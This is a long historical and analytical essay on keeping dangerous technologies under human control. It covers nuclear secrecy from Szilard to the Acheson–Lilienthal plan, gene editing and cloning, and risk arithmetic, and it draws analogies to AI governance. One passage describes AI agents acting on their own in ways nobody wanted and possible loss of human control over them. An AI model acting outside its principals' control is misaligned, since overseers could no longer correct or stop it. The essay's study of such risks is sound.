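# Keeping powerful technology under human control: nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, human cloning and AI

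## What it means to control a dangerous technology

Controlling a dangerous technology means deciding whether to build it, who may hold it and how they may use it, and making sure it stops on command. The problem took its modern form in the 1940s with the atomic bomb, a single weapon that could destroy a city. Scientists and governments have since faced versions of it in genetic engineering and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). One misuse or accident could kill very large numbers of people or do lasting damage to civilisation, yet the same knowledge could also bring medicine, energy or wealth. Human cloning poses no such danger, but it raised the same question of whether people can hold back something that science has made possible.

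### The argument

Many people have concluded that control is the central problem. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Some technologies bring large benefits and could also cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody can uninvent them, because what one group has discovered another can discover again.
3. A simple ban would give up the benefits, so it is costly and people will resist it.
4. The main task is therefore to keep these technologies under human control and pointed at good ends.

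Governments adopted something very close to this within months of Hiroshima. On 15 November 1945, President Harry Truman read reporters a declaration he had signed with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada (Truman Library, 1945). The three leaders wanted to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy and promote its peaceful use, and they conceded that no nation could keep a monopoly on the weapon. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, started from the same two aims. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied those years for lessons about AI and found that planners ruled out a plain ban because it would have meant giving up the benefits.

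The second premise is open to doubt. The philosopher Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which argues that some future invention could devastate civilisation by default, states that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent". The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) disagree in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Drawing on the history of the bomb's spread and the recollections of its designers, they argue that building one takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill that equations and diagrams cannot fully record. If design work stops and no new generation learns from the old one, the skill dies out, and anyone who wants the weapon back must partly reinvent it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the argument from the designers to the whole weapons complex, including its materials and institutions, which a state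 could deliberately dismantle.

MacKenzie and Spinardi rightly call their claim qualified. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, had no bomb-makers to learn from, yet it went from its start in October 1941 to a test explosion in July 1945. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because recovering a lapsed skill would probably take long enough to give the world some warning.

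The third premise depends on how large the benefits are, and in 1946 the benefits of atomic energy were mostly hopes. The *Acheson–Lilienthal Report*, excerpted by Atomic Archive, even raised the possibility that the greatest benefit would be in treating cancer. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the economic value of nuclear technology was still unclear then, whereas AI is already a major economic technology. A ban also sacrifices less when people can separate the dangerous application from the useful ones, which is often possible in genetics but was very hard in atomic energy.

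### Five meanings of control

People use the word "control" for at least five things, and a measure that secures one of them may do nothing for the others.

Controlling a dangerous technology can mean controlling whether anyone builds it. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work that might lead to a bomb.

Controlling a dangerous technology can mean controlling who has it. By Bostrom's count in 2019, nine states had nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knew, no private group had ever possessed one.

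Controlling a dangerous technology can mean controlling its deliberate use, which depends on the choices of its rightful holder. In August 1945 American crews bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on their government's orders, with weapons that worked as their designers intended. The bombs were fully under human control, and they killed tens of thousands of people. Human control therefore does not ensure that a technology is used for good ends.

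Accidents and unauthorised use are a separate problem because the holder chooses neither. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American destroyers attacked Soviet submarines without knowing that each carried a nuclear torpedo. *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021) retells one officer's later account that his captain ordered the crew to arm the torpedo before others talked him down. The comparable event in biology is an escape from the laboratory. Physical, biological or digital barriers against such escapes are called containment.

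Finally, it can mean controlling the behaviour of a technology that acts on its own. Unlike a bomb, an AI agent (a program that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one) chooses what to do next, so it may behave in ways nobody wanted even if its owner keeps it secure and means well. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert survey of AI risks, classes possible loss of control under malfunctions rather than malicious use, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says agents make the problem harder because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

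These aims can also conflict. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who began studying nuclear risk in the 1980s, gives an example (Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*). If only the president can launch, an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by killing the president first. Allowing lower-ranking commanders to launch removes that hope, but it also gives more people the means to start a war without orders.

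### Nuclear physics and the levers it offers

The nucleus of a uranium atom is large and splits fairly easily. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of the right kind, such as uranium-235, the nucleus splits into lighter ones and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. This is fission. Those neutrons can split other nuclei in turn, causing a chain reaction. If on average one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, the reaction continues at a steady rate, as in a power reactor. If more than one does, the reaction speeds up. If the number of fissions doubled at each step, about eighty steps would split roughly a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second.

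Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The main kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two kinds of uranium are almost identical chemically, so engineers separate them by their tiny difference in weight, today usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors need 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. Plutonium is made instead in reactors, where it forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A bomb requires several kilograms of either material, and producing them is slow and expensive.

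A dual-use technology or material has both peaceful and destructive uses. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel, for example, can also make bomb material if its operators enrich the uranium further. The leaders who signed the 1945 declaration recognised that military and industrial work used largely the same methods. They offered to share basic science immediately but held back the industrial details until someone could devise enforceable safeguards such as inspections.

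This checking is called verification. It means inspecting, measuring or watching to find out whether a party is keeping an agreement. The same leaders admitted that no system of safeguards would by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

Verification is far easier where there is a chokepoint, a scarce input or step that nobody can do without. The 1946 consultants built their case on uranium. In the chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy came from clay or iron. But uranium was the only natural substance that could maintain a chain reaction, and rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions, so inspectors would have a limited area to survey. They also included thorium, because someone who already had a fair amount of uranium could use thorium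 to make more explosive.

They claimed only a decade or two of validity for this scheme, and one of their forecasts failed sooner. They thought that, for the foreseeable future, people could not reproduce on earth the fusion of light nuclei that powers the sun, but the United States exploded a hydrogen device in 1952. The chokepoint still survived, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off.

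### Genes, cloning and editing

DNA is a long molecule that stores a cell's hereditary instructions as a sequence of four chemical units. A gene is a stretch of that sequence, and most familiar genes carry the instructions for a protein. Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. Typically, they use enzymes to cut a gene out of one organism's DNA, splice it into a small ring of DNA and put the ring into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides.

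The "nuclear" in nuclear transfer refers to the cell nucleus, the compartment that holds most of a cell's DNA. A biologist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell and stimulates the egg to develop. The embryo is a near-exact genetic copy of whoever supplied the body cell. Reproductive cloning means bringing such an embryo to birth.

Gene editing changes a living cell's DNA at a chosen place. In the best-known method, CRISPR, a short guide molecule steers a cutting protein to a matching DNA sequence, and the change occurs as the cell repairs the cut. Editing an embryo, egg or sperm is called heritable genome editing because the change can pass to later generations, unlike a change to a patient's blood cells.

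That boundary lends itself to a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to one line of work. In March 2019 a group of CRISPR researchers and bioethicists called for one on creating gene-edited children. According to Getz and Dellaire's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* (2019), it would have halted the implantation of edited embryos and the use of edited eggs or sperm to create children, while laboratory research and the editing of non-reproductive cells continued. This would have preserved most of the technology's benefits.

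Biology, however, has no scarce material like uranium to control. Every organism contains DNA, and even a small sample of a dangerous virus or bacterium can multiply in a suitable host or broth. Anyone who wants a chokepoint has to create one. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

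### Why small risks add up

Control has to last as long as the technology does. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in any one year is *p*. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the risk of failure is 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Multiplying 1% by 50 overstates the risk at 50%, and the error grows with time. Over a century, multiplication gives 100%, while the true figure is 63%. If several parties hold the technology, the exponent becomes the number of holders times the number of years. Ten holders with a risk of 0.1% each per year therefore also have a combined risk of about 39% over 50 years, because the tenfold increase in holders cancels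 the tenfold reduction in each holder's risk.

| Yearly risk per holder | Holders | Years | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50 | 39% |
| 0.3% | 1 | 50 | 14% |
| 1% | 1 | 50 | 39% |
| 3% | 1 | 50 | 78% |

The 1% figure is Hellman's estimate of the annual chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Ten per cent seemed too high to him because the odds against going some sixty years without such a war would then be more than 500 to 1. A tenth of a per cent seemed too low because it would mean expecting civilisation to last about a thousand years under present policies, through perhaps ten crises as grave as the Cuban missile crisis. The lower bound is plainly a judgement, and he claims only that the true figure lies between roughly 0.3% and 3% a year, which is equivalent to between 14% and 78% over fifty years in the table. Other estimates are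 lower. In a survey presented at the Harvard Kennedy School, experts gave a median 5% chance of a nuclear war killing at least 10 million people by 2045, or about a quarter of a per cent a year.

Vinton Cerf, a co-inventor of the internet's basic protocols and Hellman's friend, would rather not use such figures. He thinks that people distrust or distort them, and that the record of near misses is alarming enough. He may well be right about what persuades people, but nobody can compare safeguards without a number.

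The formula also makes two assumptions, and neither is quite true.

This calculation assumes that the yearly risk, *p*, stays constant. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis held more than 10% of all the risk of the 66 years after 1955, but he uses a constant rate because nobody can foresee when the next such month will come. Variation from year to year does not make the calculation overstate the risk, provided that *p* is the true average. However, the calculation does overstate the risk when the average itself is uncertain. If the average yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the mean is still 1%, but the 50-year risk falls from 39% to 33%.

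It also assumes that failures are independent, so that a failure in one place or year does not change the chances in another. If ten holders always failed together because of a shared flaw, they would count as one holder, and the 39% would fall to 5%. Inside a single facility, dependence raises the risk instead. Designers multiply the small chances that each barrier fails, but the result is too low if one tired worker can defeat two barriers at once.

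*The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) shows both the use of the formula and its weakness. American records for 2004 to 2010 listed four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories would have an 18% chance of at least one escape over ten years, though most escapes would not start a pandemic. The 18% is only as reliable as the 0.2%, and such estimates can vary widely. The Department of Homeland Security first put the chance of an escape over 50 years from a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas at more than 70%, and later at 0.11%. A National Research Council committee rejected the second figure, partly because of how the department had treated dependencies.

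### Four questions to ask of each case

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years amount to a single observation, because one large shock could have sent events another way. They therefore look at how people behaved along the way and put less weight on how it ended. The same caution applies to genetic engineering, cloning and AI, and four questions make the cases comparable:

1. Who was to control what? States owned nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies develop most AI, so the people who must agree to any control are different.
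2. By what lever? It may be a chokepoint, an inspection, a lock on a weapon, a law or a promise among scientists.
3. Against what pressure? Barnard and colleagues judged other nations' incentive to develop atomic energy "overwhelming". Profit, prestige and curiosity can push just as steadily.
4. With what result? The answer can differ for each of the five meanings of control, and the absence of a catastrophe settles less than it seems to. At a risk of 1% a year, half a century passes quietly about six times in ten.

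## Secrecy, the atomic bomb and the first warnings, 1933–1945

Before any government took an interest in nuclear energy, a few physicists tried to control it by keeping quiet about it. The first was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had left Nazi Germany for London. Some leaders of AI companies now compare themselves with him. In the autumn of 1933 he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". By his own account, Szilard was crossing a London street when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction, and someone could make a bomb from it. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) notes that a year earlier Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic weapons are so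 destructive that nations have to form a world government to control them.

Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 to keep the idea secret. Patents usually make inventions more public, a point Grace raised in a question to the historian in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, but Szilard persuaded the British government to declare his patent secret, and in 1936 he assigned it to the Admiralty. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history of the episode, calls patenting the only means then open to a scientist who wanted to restrict the use of his work, but it had almost no effect.

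In 1935 Szilard made a more ambitious proposal, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Senior British physicists responded coolly. They suspected him of wanting money from his patent, found secrecy alien to science, and thought his chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the chain reaction, since he had not yet found an element that would sustain one. Szilard had expected this reception, and wrote that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late.

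### The campaign of 1939

The missing element turned out to be uranium. In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split its nucleus, and the news reached Szilard in New York the following month. Nobody yet knew whether fission released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet until they found out, but Fermi dismissed the idea with "Nuts!"

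Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Ord has noticed AI researchers and safety specialists misunderstanding each other in the same way.

In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was the other serious contender. He explained the danger and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on a policy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about other business and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

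The Columbia group had just found the same thing. On 15 March, as they finished their papers, German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi not to publish. He disagreed but accepted the majority's decision, and the journal agreed to delay publication.

Szilard's friends then cabled abroad a plan to keep results secret while protecting scientists' credit for them. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr, a leading Danish atomic physicist, doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

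Joliot-Curie refused. Weart reconstructs his team's reasons from their papers and later recollections:

- He believed in open science and disliked secrecy on principle.
- The French did not expect everyone to keep an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group.
- If rivals published first, the team might not get money to develop nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb.
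- Copies passed around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
- An American press release had wrongly suggested that a group in Washington had already published the main result.

Szilard cabled to correct the last point, without success. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about two and a half, but their paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect.

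Any laboratory could break such a pact alone. If six laboratories each had an independent 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that all six would was 0.9^6, or 53%. Ord connects the episode with what Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. When any one party can act for all, the most optimistic party decides. They propose taking a vote or following the median opinion, as the three men in New York had done.

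After the French paper, physicists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, which began to support uranium research. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet work. Silence could probably have caused only a limited delay, since, according to Ord, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another after hearing about fission.

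### Voluntary censorship in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act, and proposed paying young physicists for the papers they gave up. By April 1940 the only response he had received was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists might censor themselves.

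Some physicists were already beginning to withhold their work. Szilard had held back a long paper on how to build a reactor, and he persuaded a Columbia student to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper arguing that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, could be turned into a new element, later named plutonium, that would also split. Turner agreed to delay publishing it.

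Then in June two physicists at Berkeley, who had missed the connection with fission, published the first step of Turner's process. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee cleared the harmless papers for publication, circulated the rest among a few approved researchers, and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates.

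Within weeks the censorship covered all American fission research, without any law or government order. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but the fall of France had changed his mind and many others'. It also helped that nearly all important American physics papers went through the office of one journal editor, so the journals could block a paper even if a laboratory wanted to publish it.

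Weart thinks Turner's withheld paper could have been an essential clue for the Germans. But by Ord's account, German scientists worked out the plutonium route on their own in July 1940, only two months after Turner wrote to Szilard.

### Did a withheld measurement mislead Germany?

The strongest claim for secrecy concerns graphite, a form of carbon. Neutrons from fission move too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, so a reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In early 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons. Szilard wanted to keep the result secret and Fermi lost his temper, but the head of their group at Columbia eventually asked Fermi not to publish.

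Later that year German physicists measured neutron absorption in carbon and got a figure that was far too high. They gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. Their main source was a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart concludes that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

The German error probably came from impure graphite. Boron, a common impurity, absorbs neutrons strongly, and the Nuclear Museum credits Szilard with helping to identify it and working with suppliers to remove it. Publishing Fermi's number might have prompted the Germans to check their samples, and Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably forced them to rely on heavy water. Ord adds that publication might not have helped them, because Soviet scientists published an accurate value in a leading American journal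 in 1940 and the Germans do not seem to have noticed.

Graphite was also only one of the obstacles to a German bomb. Germany had the industrial capacity to build one, since by Ord's figures it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But it had driven out many of its scientists, and the physicists who remained never made the case for a large programme. Secrecy probably reduced the chance of a German bomb a little, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it prevented one.

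### How fear of Germany started a race

As a precaution against Hitler, Szilard urged his colleagues to keep quiet about their work and pressed governments to move quickly. He persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Physics World's *Leo Szilard* describes as a warning that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up the uranium committee, which achieved little.

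The most important warning came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain. In early 1940 they estimated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235, compared with tons of material in earlier estimates for other designs. Their figure was too low, but it made the bomb look like a feasible industrial project. In a secret memorandum, they argued that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon, so the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of another one. They therefore urged Britain to start work at once, even if it never intended to attack with the weapon.

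This argument holds even without evidence that the rival is close, as long as he might be. Frisch later explained that the idea was fairly obvious and that some German had very probably had it too.

The British committee that followed reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The head of the American uranium committee filed his copy away, and his scientists learned of the report only when the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain and told them. The United States committed fully to building a bomb in 1942. At about the same time, the German army and ministry gave their own work a lower priority, and the program the Americans were racing against nearly stopped.

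They did not know this, partly because the Allies did surprisingly little spying on the German programme until after the 1944 landings in France. Because they knew so little, some of them feared in 1943 that Germany might be storing radioactive poisons, and they studied using such poisons as a weapon themselves. They dropped the idea once they judged a German attack of this kind unlikely.

Ord still thinks the race was reasonable given what people knew, since Hitler with the only bomb would have been worse than anything the race risked. Einstein was less forgiving, and said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail. But better information would not necessarily have slowed the race. News that Germany had stalled might have slowed the Americans, but the Germans would very likely have sped up if they had learned how far the Americans had got.

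### Could one explosion set fire to the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion, which would be hotter than anything ever seen on earth, could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would heat the air next to them, and the burning could spread around the planet. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he put the question to colleagues including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the work, recalled thinking that Nazi slavery would be better than running any chance of ending mankind.

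To find the answer, the physicists compared how fast hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. If losses exceed gains at every temperature, any fire goes out. New calculations soon convinced the group, including Teller, that they do. Teller had reached his alarming first result by using very cautious assumptions.

The fullest account of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere dates from August 1946, more than a year after the first test. In it, three Manhattan Project scientists, including Teller, deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen would react. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at about a hundred billion degrees losses were only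 1.6 times gains.

A second, much larger barrier was the amount of fuel needed. A bomb would have to fission more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium completely to heat enough air to that temperature. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium and fissioned only a small part of it. Even so, the three scientists admitted that their argument was complex and lacked enough experimental support, and they called for more work. In 1979 weapons physicists in California showed that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way.

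The answer was right, but Ord is uneasy about how the scientists reached it. Secrecy ruled out review by anyone outside the project, and the people checking the danger badly wanted the bomb. A calculation that rules out disaster can be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a serious mistake, and a mistake would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that is an expected loss of 23,000 lives, not counting future generations. The inputs are only illustrative, but they show why a very small probability of disaster does not by itself make a risk acceptable.

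American weapons scientists did make a mistake of this sort in 1954. They expected the hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A threefold error would have exceeded the 1946 margin of 1.6, but it would have been far too small to close the gap between kilograms and a thousand tonnes. The world was therefore safer than Ord's comparison suggests, although the procedure was as weak as he says. He would have set up a separate team to repeat the analysis and another to argue against going ahead, and the project could have done both without giving up its secrecy.

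### Why the work outlasted its reason

By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined only to deter Hitler, and he left that December. Almost nobody followed him. He later recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether the physics would work and others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan.

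Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, but by then the project had its own momentum. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak and had cost $1.83 billion by the end of the war. The main argument for using the bomb on Japan was that an invasion would kill far more people. Ord also lists less creditable arguments, such as ending the war before the Soviet Union could claim a share in occupying Japan. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Ord reasonably regards this as a terrible reason.

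In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, told the scientists not to consider or suggest policy on the atomic bomb, so the people who had thought longest about its consequences had no proper channel for their advice.

### What the spies took

Secrecy was aimed mainly at Germany, but the Soviet Union, an American ally from 1941, broke it. In September 1941 John Cairncross, the private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of Britain's feasibility report at about the time American scientists saw it. Spies told Soviet physicists in 1943 that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, and others later supplied the details of the plutonium bomb. One Soviet estimate puts the stolen material at 10,000 typewritten pages. Historians often say the spying brought forward the first Soviet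 test, in 1949, by a year or two.

Secrecy itself sometimes gave information away. Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that an American project existed because prominent physicists had stopped appearing in the journals. In August 1945 the American government released an official account of the project, but a later edition left out a sentence about an effect that can stall reactors. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the omission that the effect mattered. Using the bomb revealed the most valuable secret, that it worked.

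Katja Grace looked for lessons in Szilard's efforts at secrecy in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions and warns that nobody had separately vetted them. She finds that Szilard got many sensitive results withheld and encouraged others to do the same. This probably slowed the German programme on average, but it may not have mattered much, because Germany was far behind for unrelated reasons. His patent neither kept the idea secret nor alerted the military.

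Ord, too, credits Szilard with successes, but he is more pessimistic about secrecy in general. He estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes within about two months to two years, despite wartime security. He therefore doubts that an AI developer could build a powerful system first and then use its lead to make the system safe, because rivals would be close behind. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, presents both views and calls secrecy a contested theme.

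Grace and Ord disagree less than they seem to, since Grace deals mostly with publication and Ord puts more weight on espionage. Physicists can agree to keep a result out of journals for a few months or years, but this does little to protect it from a rival with spies in the laboratory. Ord also concedes that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including an established spy network and many recruits who believed in communism.

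### Warnings about the world after the war

Bohr drew a different conclusion from the weakness of secrecy. An American monopoly could not last, so he wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and offer a partnership in controlling it. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 but failed to persuade him. Roosevelt received him warmly in August, and Ord writes that Bohr convinced him. That is doubtful, because in September Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret from the world and ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians.

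In hindsight the offer would have given away little, since Soviet spies already had much of the information. Ord does not claim to know whether it would have prevented an arms race. Stalin might have accepted it and built his own bomb anyway.

In June 1945, a committee under the physicist James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory argued in a report that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. The committee asked the government to first demonstrate the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but was unable to see the secretary of war. That month, a scientific panel that included Fermi and Oppenheimer considered various kinds of demonstration and reluctantly concluded that none was likely to end the war.

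Teller made the opposite case in July, arguing that people would be more determined never to use the bomb again if they saw what it did in war. The Chicago scientists feared that using it would set a precedent. Both effects are plausible, and eighty years without another nuclear attack do not show which was stronger.

On 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the detailed terms of surrender and still refused them, and to weigh the danger of an arms race before deciding. The petition went through army channels and never reached him. On 26 July the Allies demanded Japan's unconditional surrender without mentioning a new kind of weapon. The United States bombed Hiroshima eleven days later.

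## The plan for international ownership of atomic energy, 1945–1949

Once the world knew about the bomb, secrecy could no longer be the main way to control it. The United States now adopted a policy similar to Bohr's unsuccessful 1944 proposal to offer the Soviet Union a part in control. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush proposed that the United States share its atomic knowledge in stages, under United Nations inspection, and convert its bombs to peaceful uses in the last stage. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a modified version to Moscow in December. Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

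Byrnes had earlier taken a harder line. Zaidi and Dafoe say he changed his mind when he saw that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. They find that people backed international control for very different reasons, and that it may need the support of those who think mainly in terms of national power. They also explain why people took such a radical idea seriously. People expected the next major war to destroy whole cities, and the last one had discredited ordinary politics. Governments were already founding new institutions such as the United Nations, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb were campaigning for international control.

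The United States now needed a detailed plan. Byrnes gave the job to a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, which appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who headed a public power agency, was the chairman. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The consultants worked almost full time for seven weeks. They had expected only to list options, but they agreed on one plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

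### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

Barnard and colleagues began with the obvious plan, in which every country would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. They unanimously concluded that this plan would fail.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report rejected a treaty that relied on inspection alone, mainly because atomic plants are dual-use. If a country may lawfully run a reactor that makes plutonium, inspectors have to find out what it intends to do with the plutonium, and other countries must rely largely on its good faith. Fear that a rival is cheating gives each country a strong motive to cheat first, so such a treaty would help to create the danger it was supposed to prevent.

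Inspection would also be a huge and unpleasant job. One gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone.

Inspectors would also fall behind the people they were inspecting. An agency that did no research of its own would soon miss new methods, and its inspectors could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Good scientists would not want the job, and the consultants feared that it would attract the kind of men who had enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol.

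The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had no working inspection system to draw on, so figures such as its 300 inspectors were estimates. It kept a role for inspection but aimed to give inspectors an easier question to answer.

### What the Authority would own

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed transferring dangerous atomic work from nations to an international body, the Atomic Development Authority. If the Authority alone could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove its owner's motive. The same would be true of an enrichment plant or a reactor that made plutonium.

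This works only if there are few things to watch, and the need for uranium kept the number small. Even with a hidden supply of ore, a secret programme would still have to complete several other difficult steps, each illegal in itself. The consultants believed nobody could hide a programme large enough to be a threat.

The Authority would have owned or controlled:

- all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, along with the mines, refineries and stockpiles
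- all enrichment plants and all reactors that made plutonium, including the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford
- all research on atomic explosives

Apart from its control of raw materials, the Authority would have done little large-scale inspection. Its own engineers would have done most of the checking when they visited national reactors to give technical advice. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might have taken its evidence to the International Court, which could have asked the country to let the Authority in.

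A country that hid one good mine would have escaped the most important check, so the plan depended heavily on the search for uranium. The consultants expected geologists to discover many new deposits and wanted the Authority to have a permanent right to resurvey any region.

### Safe and dangerous activities

The consultants wanted the Authority to have a monopoly only on dangerous activities. In the chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, they warned that a complete monopoly would be hard to live under and might make the plan lose public support. They called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve after small changes, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making a weapon from that. Everything else could stay in national or private hands, with a licence where necessary.

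Radioactive tracers for medicine and research were clearly safe. Small research reactors were also clearly safe because they could not produce a significant amount of bomb material. Power reactors were less clearly safe, but the consultants would allow countries to run them if the fuel was "denatured" and the reactor contained no uranium or thorium that could turn into new explosive. They estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs.

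Even these reactors needed fuel made in the dangerous ones. The Authority would have generated about as much power as nations did, so it would have owned roughly half of the world's atomic power. The consultants also expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as the science changed, so the Authority would have had to keep redrawing it.

### Denatured fuel

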